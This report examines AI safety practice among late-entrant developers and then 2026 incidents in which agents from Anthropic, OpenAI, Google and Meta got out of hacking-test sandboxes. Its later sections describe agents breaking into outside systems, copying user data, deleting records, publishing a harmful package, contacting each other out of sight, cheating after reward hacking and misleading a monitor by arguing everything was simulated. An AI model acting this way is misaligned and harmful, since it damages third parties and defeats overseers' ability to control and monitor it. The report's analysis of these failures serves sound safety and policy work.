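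### What late entrants copied and what they left behind

The quickest practice for late entrants to copy was the training that makes a chatbot helpful and polite and gets it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI and Anthropic published the method in 2022. People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers the second rates highly. Anthropic also released a large set of these comparisons for anyone to use. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes a round of training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

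This borrowing worked well for ordinary requests. In Holistic AI's tests, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax gave safe responses more than 99 per cent of the time, level with the American models, and DeepSeek's did so 94 per cent of the time. Companies also had a commercial reason to do this training, since it makes a chatbot more useful and less embarrassing. The models differed much more in how well they resisted jailbreaks. MiniMax's resisted all of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42 per cent and one of Alibaba's Qwen models resisted 32 per cent. MiniMax also entered late, so its result shows that a late start does not make low scores on such a test inevitable.

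Some late entrants may also have copied the leaders' models more directly, by training on their answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, says that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The report is hardly neutral, since it treats Chinese AI as a threat to the United States and calls for penalties. If the charge is right, it would help explain why capabilities spread faster than safety practices. A model trained on another model's answers can learn its skills, and also its refusals if the copier keeps them in the training data. But this training doesn't copy the filters that run outside the original model or the tests its developer ran before release.

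The late entrants have copied least in testing for dangerous abilities. The Index gives Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment, and none of the four has published a safety framework. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it reported results for programming but none for hacking, safeguards or hijacking.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a wider count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had a result out by the day of release. The percentage probably overstates the problem, because a minor variant counts as much as a flagship model, and companies may test without publishing. But unpublished tests are of little use to a hospital or bank deciding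 whether to install a model.

### Does anything compel them?

Customers have mostly pushed late entrants toward lower prices. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95 per cent when it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into some of its software. Buyers have a direct interest in agents that resist hijacking, but much less in whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, just as Chinese car buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust. Someone other than the customer therefore has to insist on safeguards against dangers like that.

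The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to deal with risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model's sale in Europe. The power to restrict sales resembles the Chinese aviation agency's power to ground an airline, but it is much weaker against an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

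Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must prove compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. When the code took effect, signers could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

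So far, whether a company signed the code reveals little about its practice. Mistral signed the whole code and has the lowest score in the Index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. The Index stopped collecting evidence two months before enforcement began, so it can't show what enforcement will achieve, but it does show companies preparing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though the first four had also weakened their pledges to pause.

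Chinese developers have a more awkward choice. The commentary on 虎嗅网 argues that signing up to European rules could conflict with Chinese limits on sending advanced models abroad, while staying out means higher costs and no say in how the rules develop. Enforcement may also be slow to reach them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement, and the Commission's first reported inquiries into escaped AI agents concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

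California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The duty to publish a framework applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares small companies a burden but also exempts some late entrants with very capable models. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, although investors valued the company at about $65 billion by July 2026. A company can therefore come within six months of the leaders and still be too small for the rule, even though the harm a model could cause does not depend on its developer's revenue.

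Voluntary promises have done little to improve safety practice at the companies at the bottom of the table. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and 14 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. By June 2026, neither Mistral nor Z.ai had done so. Mistral has since signed another voluntary declaration, the Paris Call, which promises ways to shut AI systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a French safety group says the declaration lacks enforcement power. In September, xAI and five other companies joined a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the agreement as self-regulation.

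China regulates its developers more tightly than any of these agreements would. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. The Index's reviewers attribute the Chinese companies' grades largely to such rules. They describe the companies' readiness to leave the greatest dangers to the government as "complete passivity". That seems a little harsh, since airlines also leave much to their regulator, but relying on a regulator works only if it is examining those dangers.

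CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tests AI models for safety. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and found nine to be medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of CAICT's published results leave out company names, so they put little public pressure on the companies. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, but ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that later rounds covered much less. In July 2026 the authorities began building a new state-led benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and false answers among the concerns behind it.

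China's rules have been strictest about political content, and developers seem to have complied with that part. CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects and found that its Chinese answers matched about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points, while its English answers matched only 7 per cent. Some of the difference may come from the model's Chinese training text, which censors had already shaped. But if the rules explain much of it, Chinese developers can build in a control quickly when the state makes market access depend on it.

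## AI agents that got out of their test environments in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have the four highest scores in the AI Safety Index. In 2026 all four disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. At Anthropic, Google and Meta, the models got out because a test that should have been closed off had an open internet connection. The companies could have borrowed the practice of checking that a dangerous test is isolated before starting it from almost any field that handles dangerous things, since the precaution is much older than AI.

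Most of these tests measured how well a model could hack, which a developer needs to know before it can choose safeguards. In an exercise called capture the flag, the tester hides secret information on a computer inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tells the model to break in and find it. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do, and this leaves the sandbox as nearly the only protection for outsiders.

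### Tests with an open internet connection

In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four such cases. Each time, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Seven runs led to break-ins, and each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its surroundings were real |
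|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems | Concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
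| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |

A contractor called Irregular had built all four exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither company knew the connection was open, and attributes it to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

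The water test for American steamboat boilers was a similar precaution, because a weak boiler is far less dangerous if it fails when full of water than when full of steam. In the same way, a tester can try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox before putting a model in it.

It is much harder to find the fault afterwards. Anthropic's review in July covered 141,006 runs and found six that had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Before that, it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. If a company reads a random 1 per cent of its records, the chance that it sees at least one of six bad runs is

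1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6 per cent

Reading 10 per cent would raise the chance to 47 per cent. Even the July review missed a batch of records, and Anthropic did not find the Opus 4.6 case until August. It then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had begun a major security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it overlooked tests, especially those that contractors ran. These had looked fairly safe because everything inside them was supposed to be fictional. The Emirates' nuclear regulator had been warier of its suppliers, and inspected their factories instead of relying on their Korean licence.

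Irregular also worked for Anthropic's competitors. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for letting one of its models onto the internet, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May during another Irregular test, though they reportedly took no information. Hiring a specialist contractor is a sensible way to borrow expertise, but one contractor's mistake can affect all its customers, and these three rivals turned out to share a weakness.

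OpenAI's best-known case was different because the company had tested its sandbox, and its models got out through flaws that nobody knew about. In July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, largely to look for answers to their test. A check for open connections would not have stopped them. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning and had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI calculates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. Uber's test car in Tempe also had a working protection that was not switched on.

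### Models that explained away the evidence

An open connection does not explain why the models used it to attack strangers. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had received false information about its surroundings. By September it had changed its mind and found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. This moved some of the blame from the equipment to the model, whose role in these tests was more like the operator's. The IAEA's experts had gone the other way after Chernobyl, moving much of the blame from the operators to the reactor.

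Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then argued that the internet must be simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from several points in the run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In this respect, AI developers can learn more from a failure than airlines can, because accident investigators can't rerun a captain's decision with a clearer view of the runway.

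Another of Anthropic's tests is less convincing. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. But they presumably had not seen the false statement about internet access either, so the test can't separate the model's own bias from the effect of what Anthropic had told it.

That false statement may have done a lot of damage. Developers test models in thousands of invented settings and deliberately make many of them realistic, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation will usually be right. People can also mistake a real event for an exercise. On 11 September 2001, American air defence staff who had an exercise scheduled asked whether the first report of a hijacking was "real-world or exercise", and the person on the telephone answered them. Claude worked for many hours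 with nobody to ask, and the early version of Opus 4.6 could not abandon its task.

In aviation, a first officer is supposed to speak up when a captain continues despite danger, though this safeguard failed near Busan. AI companies use a second AI system to monitor the first. When Anthropic ran one kind of monitor over the records afterwards, it caught the other main cases but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. Older fields have little experience with equipment that can mislead the system monitoring it. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

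Newer models did better in a recreation of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse.

Training may have encouraged the recklessness. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini (2026) quotes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, points out that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes the model more likely to cheat again. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not go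 nearly as far. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5, for which Anthropic found no single root cause.

Impossible tasks seem to make escapes more likely. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the escaped agents discussed with one another. A model has more reason to look for a solution outside the rules when it can't succeed within them and has no accepted way to give up.

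### The warning that did not reach TWA

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the plane for its approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, which was too low for the ground ahead. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

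The FAA set up a national programme for reporting such close calls in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA therefore took over collecting the reports in April 1976. It had no power over pilots' licences, and it removed names before sharing its findings. The FAA also agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots reported promptly. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes.

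OpenAI missed a similar internal warning. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by the agents caused a shared system to fail. The leaders who handled the failure did not understand that the agents had been communicating. They had the system repaired and let the hacking tests resume, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access.

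A programme like NASA's might have helped OpenAI's staff but would have done little for Anthropic. The United crew knew they had nearly hit a mountain, whereas nobody at Anthropic knew in January that Claude had broken into anything, so nobody could report it. Airlines' routine analysis of flight recorder data is a better model because it can find unsafe approaches that no pilot has reported. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already discussed what information investigators would need from AI developers, including the tools an agent used and its written reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI had kept such records but had not read enough of them.

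### How one disclosure led to another

Hugging Face made the first disclosure, announcing a break-in on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July |
| 30 July | Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | OpenAI's disclosure |
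| 4 August | Agents in British government tests took harmful actions online | The government's own testing |
| 5 August | A Meta model broke into another company | Probably the earlier disclosures |
| Early September | OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | A Reuters report |
| 9 September | Anthropic found a fourth case, from January | Gathering records for an outside review |
| 16 September | OpenAI described six more incidents | Its new disclosure policy |
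| Mid-September | Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May | A *Wall Street Journal* report |
| Late September | An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal in June | OpenAI's email to the Australian government |
| 9 October | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic's own investigation |
| Mid-October | OpenAI described four more incidents, making 19 | OpenAI's review of past runs |

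Anthropic's first report is the clearest example of one company learning from another. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and gave that disclosure as the reason. It stopped its hacking tests the same day and had found three cases by the next day. It also used details from OpenAI's account to build new tests for its own models. When Anthropic published its findings, it urged other developers to search their records. Meta's announcement came six days later and named the same contractor, Irregular, so Anthropic's report probably prompted Meta to search its records or Irregular to warn Meta.

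Journalists played a larger part in the later disclosures. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters had revealed it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI then said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Within days, it released six more reports and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Google also confirmed its case only after press coverage, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* accuses it of keeping quiet for months. One company's disclosure could prompt others to check their records, but it did not always lead them to publish what they found.

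Public databases can't make up for this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that builds entries from news reports. Its *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) lists break-ins at two companies but adds, in a computer-generated explanation, that no direct harm had yet occurred. Even a more accurate monitor based on news reports could include only incidents that somebody had already made public.

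OpenAI published its full technical report on Hugging Face 36 days after admitting responsibility, much sooner than most final reports on air crashes. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own study of the models' behaviour on the same day.

### Three months to tell Australia

On 19 June, about three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, another of OpenAI's internal agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

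OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security problems. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

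The Australian prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from within the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI's review was enormous, which may excuse some of the first 54 days. The next 29 are harder to excuse because the company already knew what its agent had done. Within three days of identifying its first cases, Anthropic notified the affected organisations it could reach.

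The choice of a public mailbox didn't help. It would be a reasonable place for an outside researcher to report a weakness, but OpenAI's own agent had already exploited this weakness. When Australia's cyber security agency issued an alert about OpenAI's agents on 24 July (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the Australian government did not yet know that one of them had been inside a government system five weeks earlier.

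The delay also shows the limits of aviation's confidential reporting as a model. Confidentiality encourages people to admit near misses, but after a break-in the victim needs to know at once who got in and what they took. AI developers need a protected way for staff to report near misses, along with a firm duty to notify victims.

### Stricter tests and unsettled rules

Anthropic now requires outside testers to confirm that a sandbox is isolated before every hacking test. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. This is the closest thing AI has to pressure-testing a boiler with water. Testers must check that each task has a solution and tell the model which systems it may attack. They should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the first instruction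 still applies if someone has left a connection open.

In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, during other evaluations and internal use. It judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. OpenAI has also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

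Testing agents without internet access is less realistic, since many of them will work on the internet once customers have them. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access in its tests for this or a similar reason. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that some of these agents created fake identities and acted against real people. A test without the internet would have been safer, but might not have revealed this behaviour. The biologists of 1975 had less of a dilemma, because they could still study a microbe in a sealed laboratory.

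Sharing warnings is still largely voluntary. Signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines. Of the four companies whose models broke into outside systems, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Google and Meta did not. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The European Commission may act sooner. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the companies' tests fall under the research exemption in the EU's AI Act, which covers testing before a model goes on the market but excludes testing in real-world conditions. A test that accidentally reaches real companies arguably counts as real-world testing, although the wording seems better suited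 to planned trials. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which developers run some of their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.
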